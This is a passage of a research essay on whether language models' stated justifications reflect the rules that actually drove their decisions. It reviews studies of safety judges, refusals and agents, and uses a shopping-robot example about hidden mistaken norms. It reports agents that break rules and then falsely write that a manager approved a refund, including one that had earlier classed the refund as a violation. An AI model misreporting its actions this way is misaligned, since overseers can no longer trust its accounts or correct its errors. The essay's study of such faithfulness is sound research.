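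Wang also ran a comparison that comes close to a deletion test. The models played with a simpler version of the rule in the prompt and without any rule, and were asked only for an action each time. Haiku matched the reference in 54.6% of decisions with the rule and 53.1% without it. Gemini did worse with the rule, at 49.3% against 55.9%. The rule may have changed individual decisions without improving the overall match rate, and this version of it didn't distinguish calling from raising. Still, these figures give little support to the assumption that a model plays by a rule because the rule is in its prompt.

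### The same policy in different words

If a written policy determines a decision, rewording the policy without changing its meaning should not change the decision. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* with models that serve as safety judges. These models read a policy and a record of another agent's actions, then classify the actions as safe or unsafe and give a reason.

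The researchers reworded a policy by changing the sentence structure, replacing words with synonyms (for example "must not" with "is prohibited from"), or moving the exceptions to the front. Three people compared six features of each new version with the original, including how strong its obligations were, what it covered and what it exempted, and all three had to agree that none of the six had changed.

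Models sometimes give different verdicts even when the prompt is exactly the same, so the researchers also ran the original prompt three times. They subtracted this background rate from the rate of changed verdicts after rewording:

excess changes = P(verdict changes after rewording) − P(verdict changes on a rerun)

As a control, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which ought to change many verdicts.

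| Judge | Changes on a rerun | Excess changes after rewording | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Moving the exceptions had the largest single effect on DeepSeek-V3.2, adding 9.1 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier-scale model in the test, changed its verdict no more often after rewording than on a rerun.

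When Weng and colleagues loosened the policy given to language-model judges, between a third and two thirds of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning changed a few per cent. These figures don't support their conclusion that judges react about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones. The judges were clearly responding to the policy's content, but its wording also influenced some verdicts, and a judge's stated reason is unlikely to mention that influence.

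The reason a model states can change with its verdict. In one case, an agent had republished public-health material from a website. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged this safe in all three runs with the original policy. It also judged it safe when the policy's sentences were in the passive voice, explaining that the agent had done "benign, public information retrieval" and nothing the policy prohibited. When the policy was reworded with synonyms, the model judged the action unsafe, saying that the agent had posted copyrighted content without checking that it was allowed to. When the exceptions were moved to the front, it again judged the action unsafe, but cited a rule against sharing private or confidential information.

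Each reason could accurately explain its own verdict, since different wordings may have drawn the model's attention to different parts of the policy, but none of the reasons is complete. Someone who reads only the second verdict would conclude that the policy prohibits what the agent did, even though the model had just cleared the same action under an equivalent policy. The researchers counted changes in verdicts but not in reasons, so nobody knows how often rewording a policy changes the rule the model cites.

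### Following an earlier action

An agent that handles many similar cases can also use its own previous decision as a guide. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in small models that run on a user's device and decide whether to carry out requests such as deleting a file or paying a refund.

Each agent worked through a list of ten items. The seventh was always off limits, for example a file under a legal hold, which forbids anyone to delete it. The third was an ordinary file in one version of the list and, in the other, a file that the legal department had released from a legal hold, so deleting it was correct. An agent that judged each file by its own status would treat the seventh item the same way in both versions.

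All 13 models broke the rule more often after a look-alike than after an ordinary item. Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5 handled the seventh item safely in 94.5% of runs after an ordinary item and in 47.1% after a look-alike. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 99.5% and 76.6%. The effect was very small in some models, such as Qwen3.8-27B, which fell from 100% to 98.9%.

To find the cause, Tian and colleagues edited the record of the agents' actions to show that they had decided to skip the look-alike instead of deleting it. Everything else stayed the same, including the notice that lifted the hold. This edit made the agents more likely to skip the seventh item too. The same edit to an ordinary item had only about a fifth of the effect. The agents' treatment of the seventh item therefore depended on what they appeared to have done with a similar one.

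The effect also grew with similarity. In one task, the agent decided whether to approve timesheets, and a 63-hour timesheet lacked the exception it needed. Nemotron-3.5 approved it in 5% of runs with no look-alike. That rose to 30% after the agent had approved a 48.5-hour timesheet that did have an exception, 91% after a 57-hour one, and 100% after a 66-hour one.

Writing each item's status next to it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model in the main test, more than restating the rule did. In two Qwen models, a simple classifier could still tell from the model's internal state that the seventh item was restricted, so the models had the information but did not apply it to that item.

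Their explanations concealed this. After paying a $2,400 refund that no manager had approved, Qwen3.5-9B wrote in its closing summary that two large refunds "had manager approval", but only the earlier one did. With the other version of the list, the model had noticed that this refund exceeded the limit and lacked approval, and had asked the user what to do. The summary cites a real rule requiring a manager's approval for large refunds, but wrongly reports that this refund met it.

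Some of these citations may be sincere because the model had misjudged the item. When the researchers asked for a one-word verdict before each action, most of the models they asked wrote "ALLOWED" for the forbidden item. But in one run Nemotron-3.5 classed a refund as a violation, paid it anyway, and later wrote in its summary that a manager had approved it. The summary contradicts the model's earlier verdict, so it can't be an honest report of a mistake.

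In the main tasks, the prompt doesn't state the rule, and the models answer without a chain of thought. Stating the rule and giving the models time to reason didn't solve the problem in a simulated telephone company, where a rule forbade agents to lift a line's suspension after the contract had ended. Nemotron-3.5 broke this rule in 18 of 384 runs after an unrelated change and in 237 of 384 after correctly lifting a similar suspension. Three other models showed smaller increases.

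### Refusals that can be predicted from the first token

Other experiments test whether a model has already settled on an answer when it starts to discuss the rules. A justification can still be faithful if the decision came first, as with the shopping robot, which chooses its trip before it cites anything. But a chain of thought is supposed to be the reasoning that leads to the answer, so a model that discusses a policy only after the outcome is fixed gives a false impression of how it got there.

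Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, examined how four open-weight models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B) decide whether to refuse a request. They gave the models thousands of harmful and harmless requests and had four other models classify each answer as a refusal or not. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the outcome from the model's internal state at the first token (a word or part of a word) of its chain of thought.

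The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen refusal higher than a randomly chosen compliant answer, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. A probe given only the text of the first token did little better than guessing, so a human reader could not have made the same prediction from that token.

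The probe may be detecting features of a request that will lead the model to refuse once it has thought about them, rather than a decision the model has already made. Similarly, anyone who knows the prices in the shop can predict what the robot will buy before it starts planning, even though the robot's rules still determine the purchase.

Ri and colleagues therefore also tested whether later reasoning changes the outcome. They cut each chain of thought short at various points and generated eight final answers from each shortened version. If *q* is the share of the eight that are refusals, their measure of disagreement is

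4*q*(1 − *q*)

which is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. A single dissenting answer gives 0.44. With only the first 20% of the reasoning in place, the average was already below 0.2 in every model, so most of the shortened versions led to the same outcome almost every time.

The later text still often looks like deliberation. In 15% to 34% of the chains of thought, the text swung at least once between favouring refusal and favouring compliance. The researchers generated 100 answers from the text before each swing and 100 from the text after it. Between 71% and 92% of the swings made no statistically significant difference to the answers. About three quarters occurred when at least 95% of the answers already went one way. A sentence such as "but this may violate the policy" could therefore have no measurable effect on the answer. When a swing did have an effect,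 it nearly always moved the answers in the direction the text suggested, so some of the deliberation was real.

Turning off the chain of thought changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of requests. None of the four models handled both harmful and harmless requests better with thinking on. Thinking made three of them comply more often with both kinds, and it made GPT-OSS-20B refuse both more often.

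### A rule absorbed in training

A model that commits to a decision early may still be following a rule. Deliberative alignment removes the policies from the training examples so that a model will learn to apply them without being shown them. A model that has learned a policy well might recognise a forbidden request at once, as an experienced driver stops at a red light without reciting the highway code. If so, the policy caused the refusal through training, and the chain of thought states it correctly afterwards.

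Ri and colleagues leave open which stage of training produces the early signal, so their results are compatible with this reply. But the reply justifies only the claim that a model could truthfully report that its training had taught it to refuse such requests, as could an agent trained with penalties for breaking rules. It does not justify the claim that the model could truthfully report having consulted the policy this time and refused as a result.

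The reply also needs evidence that the absorbed rule is the one the model cites. The early signal appears in all four models, but Yamaguchi and colleagues describe only GPT-OSS-20B as explicitly trained on safety policies. On Ri and colleagues' deliberately difficult requests, GPT-OSS-20B complied with 26.5% of the harmful ones and refused 44.9% of the harmless ones. Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful ones. If these models have absorbed a rule against helping with harm, they learned only a rough version of it. The policy a model quotes in its reasoning may be much more precise than the habit that produced the refusal.

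### When the reasoning does change the outcome

A study by Yamaguchi and colleagues, first published in July 2025, provides evidence on the other side. They gave four open-weight models 1,946 requests, many of them borderline between harmful and harmless. Each model wrote five chains of thought for each request, then five answers from each chain. An automatic grader scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

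If a model settles on an outcome before it starts to reason, the chain of thought it writes shouldn't affect that outcome. Suppose that for one request, all the answers from one chain score 0 and all those from another score 1. The standard deviation is 0.5 across all the answers but 0 within each chain, so the choice of chain accounts for all the variation. The researchers found a number of requests close to this extreme in every model. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a chain was 0.003, so the outcome was almost certain once the reasoning was complete.

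Both groups tested Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and their results conflict less than they first appear to. Ri and colleagues used their probe to compare different requests, most of which a model treats the same way every time. Yamaguchi and colleagues' evidence comes from requests that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. For such a request, the internal state at the first token is the same on every attempt that begins with the same token, so any difference in how those attempts end must come from the later text.

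To find out where in the reasoning the outcome was settled, Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 of these variable requests for each of two models and regenerated the reasoning from successive sentences. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became settled gradually. One would hope to see this in a model that works through its policies, but the experiment doesn't show whether the sentences about policy were the ones that mattered. The researchers also already knew that the reasoning made a difference for these 32 requests.

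The other model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, learned to reason by imitating text from a larger model. Whether it complied or refused often depended on the first sentence of its reasoning alone. For a request about identity theft, the researchers supplied different opening sentences and generated 15 continuations from each. When the reasoning began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", the answers scored 0.98 on average, close to full compliance. The model refused all 15 times when it began with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". The two openings had nearly the same effect on a second model that had learned from the same larger model.

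Neither opening mentions a rule. In the first, the model treats the request as its own curiosity, and in the second, as something another person wants. If the model later cites a policy against helping criminals, that policy may explain why it refuses such requests in general, but not why it refused on this attempt and complied on another, because the policy was the same both times.

### Reasons before and after a moral choice

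Researchers can also change the order directly by asking a model to reason first or decide first. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* with 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the car can save only one of two groups. The groups varied in size and in the age, sex, fitness and social status of their members.

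Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the stated reasons into 16 types. Eight concern outcomes, such as saving the most lives or saving the people with the most years left to live. The other eight concern duties, such as treating everyone equally or obeying the law. The researchers subtracted the share of duty-based reasons from the share of outcome-based ones, so a score of 1 means all the reasons concerned outcomes and a score of −1 means all concerned duties.

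| Subject of the dilemma | Reasons given before deciding | Reasons given after deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.364 | 0.576 |
| Sex | −0.143 | −0.003 |
| Social status | −0.042 | 0.103 |
| Fitness | 0.028 | 0.243 |
| All dilemmas | 0.052 | 0.230 |

Across all dilemmas, outcome-based reasons made up about 53% of the total when models reasoned before deciding and 62% when they explained afterwards. This is a more modest shift than Samway and colleagues describe when they say that models favour duties when they reason first and outcomes when they explain afterwards. When the models reasoned first, duties were in the majority for dilemmas about sex and social status. When they decided first, outcomes led for social status, and the two kinds of reason were almost evenly balanced for sex.

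The models' decisions changed depending on whether they reasoned or decided first. The researchers scored how often the models saved the larger group, from 0 for never to 1 for always. The models averaged 0.792 when they reasoned first and 0.641 when they decided first. The two sets of reasons therefore belong partly to different choices, which may need different defences, so the comparison does not establish that models decide by duties and then defend themselves by outcomes. Comparing only the cases in which a model made the same choice both ways would remove this problem.

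When the models decided before explaining, they saved fewer people, yet their explanations appealed more to outcomes. An outcome-based reason need not be about how many people are saved, since a model can defend saving one doctor over five criminals by citing what the doctor will contribute. The researchers suspect that models asked to decide immediately rely on associations from their training, such as those between a social group and its worth, and then construct a justification.

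They also found that the reasons a model gave before deciding predicted how often it saved the larger group better than the reasons it gave afterwards. This supports giving more credence to reasoning that comes first, although it is a correlation across models and doesn't show that the reasons produced any particular decision. Reasoning first doesn't always favour duties, either. Models with built-in reasoning generally gave more outcome-based reasons than similar models that reasoned only because the prompt told them to.

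### Which models and which rules

The six experiments cover different models, and the rule was not always in front of them.

| Experiment | Models | Where the rule came from |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, poker | Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Reasoner for the check against the rule | The prompt |
| Weng and colleagues, safety judges | Four small commercial models and GPT-5.6 Sol | The prompt |
| Tian and colleagues, items off limits | 13 open-weight models that run on one graphics card | Mostly unstated |
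| Ri and colleagues, refusals | Four open-weight models of up to about 20 billion parameters | Training, if anywhere |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues, refusals | Four open-weight models of up to about 20 billion parameters | Training, if anywhere |
| Samway and colleagues, car dilemmas | Models from several companies, large and small, up to early 2025 | No set rule |

Together, these findings make it unsafe to assume that a model that states a rule correctly also used it to decide. In about one decision in nine, Haiku broke a rule it had just copied out. Agents that had just followed a rule correctly then broke it and reported that they hadn't. These failures occurred when the models went from the rule to a decision, and a test that only compared their stated decisions with their actions would have missed them.

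The failures are also far from universal. DeepSeek-Reasoner contradicted its restated rule about a quarter as often as Haiku did, rewording did not affect GPT-5.6 Sol, and Qwen3.8-27B's own precedents barely affected it. Greater ability may partly explain this, but newer models do not always do better. Nemotron-3.5, which Nvidia released in August 2026, was the worst affected of the 13 models in Tian and colleagues' study. GPT-5.6 Sol is the only recent frontier-scale model in the table, and it was tested on how it judged other agents, not on how it justified its own actions.

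Both studies of refusals measured whether a model refused, not which policy it cited, so their results on timing are weaker evidence about rules than they may seem. The studies show that much of the reasoning in these models comes too late to affect the outcome, though in some cases it does affect it. To learn whether a cited policy affected the answer, researchers would have to replace only the sentences that cite it, regenerate the rest, and see whether the answer changes. Even that would test the written citation and not a rule the model had absorbed in training, which might produce the same refusal without those sentences.

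## How an unfaithful justification can hide a mistaken norm

Qwen3.5-9B's false report that a manager had approved a large refund concealed a lapse in applying the right rule. A false citation can do more damage when the agent follows a different norm from the one its owner intended, because the error recurs whenever the two norms conflict.

### What an owner can learn from a citation

Whether a justification is faithful is a separate question from whether the norm behind it is right. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes a similar distinction between whether a language model's answer is right and whether its explanation is faithful.

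Suppose an owner wants a robot never to leave a shop with an item it hasn't paid for. One robot follows that rule. Another learned its norms by watching shoppers, and its rule is never to leave with an item it hasn't scanned at the till. Both robots leave a watch on the shelf, and the owner asks why.

| | Robot follows the payment rule | Robot follows the scanning rule |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful justification | "I hadn't paid for it." The owner learns that the norm is right. | "I hadn't scanned it." The owner learns which norm to correct. |
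| Unfaithful justification | "I hadn't scanned it." The owner tries to correct a norm the robot doesn't have. | "I hadn't paid for it." The owner sees nothing wrong. |

The owner hears only the rule the robot cites, which may not be the rule it follows. If the robot follows the payment rule but cites scanning, it does no harm in the shop, though its owner may make it worse by trying to repair it. A robot that cites payment but actually follows the scanning rule will keep stealing whenever it scans an item and fails to pay.

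How much the owner learns from "I hadn't paid for it" depends on how often a robot with the wrong norm would say the same. Suppose one robot in ten follows the scanning rule, and robots with the payment rule always cite it. If *u* is the probability that a robot with the scanning rule cites payment instead, then among all the robots that cite payment, the share with the wrong norm is

0.1*u* / (0.1*u* + 0.9)

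If justifications are always faithful, *u* and the share are both 0. If *u* is one half, the share is about 5%. If every robot cites the official rule whatever norm it has, *u* is 1 and the share is 10%, the same figure the owner had before asking.

### A robot that scans but doesn't always pay

The error can stay hidden for a long time. Suppose a robot with the scanning rule makes 1,000 trips. On 960 of them, the official payment rule and the scanning rule agree about what it may take. On the other 40, it scans an item, the bank declines its card, and it leaves with the item anyway, which is theft. The payment rule therefore matches the robot's behaviour on 96% of trips.

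An owner who saw only the 96% might think the robot follows the payment rule and occasionally makes a mistake, just as 99% fidelity made the alarm-avoiding robot look honest. High agreement can hide a serious fault in real systems too. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) found that a short list of rules can match a biased classifier in 91% of cases while showing less than half its bias.

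On its first trip, the robot pays for a pair of glasses and leaves the watch. If it justifies itself faithfully, it says it left the watch because it hadn't scanned it. The owner can then ask why scanning matters and discover the error before the robot steals anything.

If the robot cites the official rule instead, it says it left the watch because it hadn't paid for it, and nothing in the shop contradicts this explanation.

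The first chance to catch the robot's mistake comes when the bank declines its card. If the owner asks why it took the watch, the robot answers that it had paid. The payment records show that it hadn't, but someone has to check them. The till's record of scanned items won't reveal the missing payment, since the robot did scan the watch.

If the owner checks *n* randomly chosen trips against the payment records, the probability of finding at least one theft is about

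1 − 0.96ⁿ

This probability is about one third for 10 trips, one half for 17 and 95% for 74. Such a check also finds the error only after a theft. The owner could test the robot with a card that the bank will decline, but would first need a reason to suspect that the robot might confuse scanning with paying, which a faithful citation would provide.

### Correcting a rule the robot doesn't use

Suppose the owner discovers one of the thefts. The robot has always cited the payment rule, so the owner assumes it has the rule but gives it too little weight, and increases the weight tenfold. But if only the program that writes the justifications uses the rule, the robot will keep stealing on about 4% of its trips. It may now call the payment rule its most important one, and the owner may start to suspect that the card reader is faulty.

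In the slides for their 2020 talk, Kasenberg and colleagues list correcting objectives and world models among the long-term aims of their work on explanation. Explanations can serve that aim only if they name the objectives the agent used. If the scanning robot cited the rule it had used, its owner would know to replace "scanned" with "paid for".

A supervisor can also make the right correction without a faithful citation, but they have to notice the theft first. In Dargasz's design, they could then tell the robot that not having paid was a reason to leave the watch. The robot would take this into account the next time the bank declined its card, even if nobody had worked out which norm led to the theft.

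Penalising the robot for each theft the owner discovers is less certain to work, because the robot might learn only to avoid leaving after the card reader has beeped.

Written instructions may not help either. Howe and Carroll (2025) found in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* that language models trained to act against their stated principles tend to reinterpret those principles to defend what they do. A robot could do the same by interpreting "paid for" to include anything it has scanned.

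### Trust where the two norms differ

An owner who has seen the robot cite the payment rule in a thousand justifications may reasonably expect it to pay in other shops too. Suppose the owner sends it to a shop where customers scan each item as they take it from the shelf and pay at a machine near the exit. The robot has satisfied its scanning rule before it reaches the machine, and no rule requires it to stop there, so it now steals on every trip instead of one in 25.

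The mistaken norm can also make the robot too strict. If the owner has already paid for a parcel online and sends the robot to collect it, the robot will leave without it because nobody scans the parcel in the shop. An owner who had heard "I hadn't scanned it" could have predicted both failures.

Explanations can persuade even experts to trust a system they would reject if they saw its actual rules. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender. They wrote an explanation that left both out and relied on features experts wanted to see, such as previous time in jail. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier if they saw this explanation instead of the classifier's actual rules.

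They also prove that even an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead people in this way.

An explanation can mislead even when every statement in it is true. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested a program that predicts who will pass the American bar exam. It predicts that Black men will fail and everyone else will pass, and uses no other information. Predicting that everyone will pass would be right 94.8% of the time, so the program's 93.7% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds.

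Correll and colleagues divided 83 people into three groups and gave each group a different amount of accurate information that had no bearing on the program's rule, such as how a candidate's grades compared with other people's. The group with the most information agreed with the program 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, and trusted it more than the group with the least. No participant fully understood what drove the predictions, though three partly did.

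The scanning robot's statement "I hadn't paid for it" is similar, since it reports a true fact that played no part in the decision. The experiment didn't test citations of rules, so it can't show how much trust one such statement would earn. But it shows that accuracy does little to keep people from being misled when they assume that everything an explanation mentions affected the decision.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines false trust as the share of the answers people judge correct that are wrong. By that measure, an owner who approved all the robot's trips would have a false-trust rate of 4% in the first shop and 100% in the shop with the payment machine near the exit.

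In that study, people accepted more of a language model's answers when they could read its reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. False trust was lowest when the explanation included arguments both for and against the answer. The robot's owner would benefit if the robot explained itself in the same way, because "I had scanned the watch, but the bank declined my card" would reveal the theft whichever rule the robot cited.

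### Records that mislead a later audit

Companies may keep an agent's justifications long after anyone remembers the decisions. Suppose the shop reports 40 missing items a year later, and an auditor searches the robot's log for trips on which it cited anything other than the payment rule. The auditor finds none, so clears the robot and looks for another culprit. If the robot had cited scanning each time, the auditor would have known to look for items that it scanned but didn't pay for.

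The log also would not show when the problem ended. If engineers had replaced the scanning rule with the payment rule after 500 trips, the robot would have given the same justifications before and after the change, so the auditor could not tell from the log which trips to check again.

Engineers might pass the error on to another robot by using the log to train a program that recognises when a robot has paid. They would be training it to treat the items taken in the 40 thefts as paid for.

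The closest experimental evidence concerns stand-in models that make a biased classifier look fairer than it is. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, fitted such models to a classifier's decisions about one group of people, then tested them on decisions about other people and on decisions by other classifiers. The models matched the new decisions about as well as the original ones, so the researchers concluded that a change in fidelity is unlikely to expose such models.

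An auditor who compared the scanning robot's old justifications with its new trips would face the same difficulty. As long as the bank declined the robot's card as often as before, the official rule would still match about 96% of what the robot did.

### When "bought" means "scanned"

In all these cases a faithful citation would have helped, because it would have contained the word "scanned". But the robot can also be wrong about when a word applies, and then even a faithful citation sounds right.

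The original shopping robot's rule against theft forbids it to leave holding an item *o* unless bought(*o*) is true. In Kasenberg and colleagues' setup, the planner relies on a labelling function, which lists the basic facts true in each state, and doesn't separately check whether anyone has paid. Suppose a programmer has written this function so that bought(*o*) becomes true as soon as the till scans the item.

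When the bank declines the card, the planner evaluates bought(watch) as true, so leaving with the watch breaks no rule. If someone asks the robot how it could take the watch, it answers that it had bought the watch. That answer is faithful by construction, because the planner used the rule about buying and treated the watch as bought. The facts the robot stores as evidence would also support the answer. Yet the robot commits the same 40 thefts as before, and it gives the same justifications, word for word, as a robot that pays.

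One could say that this robot has the right norm and a false belief about the watch, or that its norm is mistaken because "bought" only ever means "scanned" in this program. In Alcaraz's terms, the regulative norm against theft is correct, but the constitutive norm, which defines what counts as buying, is not. On either description, an engineer has to fix the labelling function but does not need to change the formula.

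An engineer can read a labelling function that a programmer wrote. Many systems instead learn to recognise such facts from data, and Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain how this can go wrong without any loss of accuracy. They consider systems in which a neural network identifies concepts in an image and a logical rule turns those concepts into a decision. For a self-driving car, the rule might be

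(pedestrian ∨ red light) ⇔ stop

Developers usually train the network only on whether the car should stop, because labelling every pedestrian and traffic light would be expensive. If the network mistakes pedestrians for red lights, the car still stops every time it should, but the network's explanation for stopping for a pedestrian cites a red light that isn't there.

Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, in which the system reaches correct decisions from misidentified concepts. It can arise whenever different combinations of concepts lead to the same decision. More data of the same kind won't necessarily prevent it. Even if the training images covered every combination of lights and pedestrians, a network that confused the two would make the same decisions as one that didn't.

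The confusion becomes dangerous when the rule changes. Marconato and colleagues imagine the same network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would drive on with pedestrians in the road, because the network labels them as red lights. A formal proof that the ambulance always stops for whatever the network labels a pedestrian would not protect them, because the proof would rely on the same faulty label.

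The car's explanation mentions a red light, so a passenger can look out of the window and see that it is wrong. The shopping robot's answer is harder to check, because people can't tell from the watch whether the payment went through. If a network learned to recognise buying only from trips on which the card worked, nothing in those trips would have taught it to distinguish payment from scanning.

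The owner could also ask how the robot knew that it had bought the watch. A program with a written labelling function could truthfully answer that the till had scanned it. A neural network has no such ready answer, so testers would have to compare its labels with the payment records, especially for trips on which the bank declined the card. Training the network on correct labels for the concepts themselves would also help, but Marconato and colleagues say that finding effective remedies that avoid the expense of such labels remains an open problem.

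### Recognising that a norm is wrong

Even a plain, faithful answer may not reveal the mistaken norm. An owner who hears "I left the watch because I hadn't scanned it" may accept this, since people normally scan things to pay for them. To object, the owner has to think of a case in which someone scans an item and doesn't pay.

People seem to be bad at finding such cases. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people rules, written in a version of temporal logic, for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some would lose, or no plan could obey them. They were right 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing.

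Participants did better on rules that guaranteed a win. When the rules allowed a loss, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. An owner who checks the scanning rule by imagining an ordinary trip to the shop would make the same mistake.

Translating the formulas into English did not measurably improve accuracy. People who knew formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, scored higher but were just as confident when they were wrong. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) also tested students and researchers with experience of temporal logic. According to Siu and colleagues' summary, these participants had several common misconceptions but tended to translate formulas into English well. Someone can therefore know what a rule means and still overlook what it permits.

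The rules in the capture-the-flag experiment had 17 to 49 symbols, and the participants were new to the game, so an owner might do better with one short rule about a familiar shop. Siu and colleagues recommend research into showing people a rule together with examples of what it allows.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) presents a program that asks the user about examples directly. The program keeps a list of all formulas up to a certain size that fit the user's answers so far. It picks two of them, finds a sequence of events that one allows and the other forbids, and asks whether that sequence is acceptable. It then removes every formula inconsistent with the answer.

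In tests, the program found all 36 target rules when it compared all the remaining candidates. After ten initial examples, it needed an average of 6.2 further questions when any sequence of events was possible. Another program always answered these questions correctly, so the tests don't show how well people would answer them.

If the shopping robot cited the rule it had actually followed, the program could compare that rule's formula with the official one. It would describe a trip on which the robot scans the watch, the bank declines the card and the robot leaves with the watch. An owner who had seen nothing wrong with the scanning rule could hardly approve of that trip, and that one answer would eliminate the scanning rule.

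The question is possible only if the program's vocabulary has separate words for scanning and paying. If its only word is "bought", no sequence of events can distinguish the two rules. Roy and Huang's program can also limit its questions to events that are possible in a model of the surroundings, and it drops any formula that no possible sequence distinguishes from its current best guess. In a model of the shop where the bank never declines a card, the payment rule and the scanning rule would count as equivalent, and the program would discard one of them without querying the owner.
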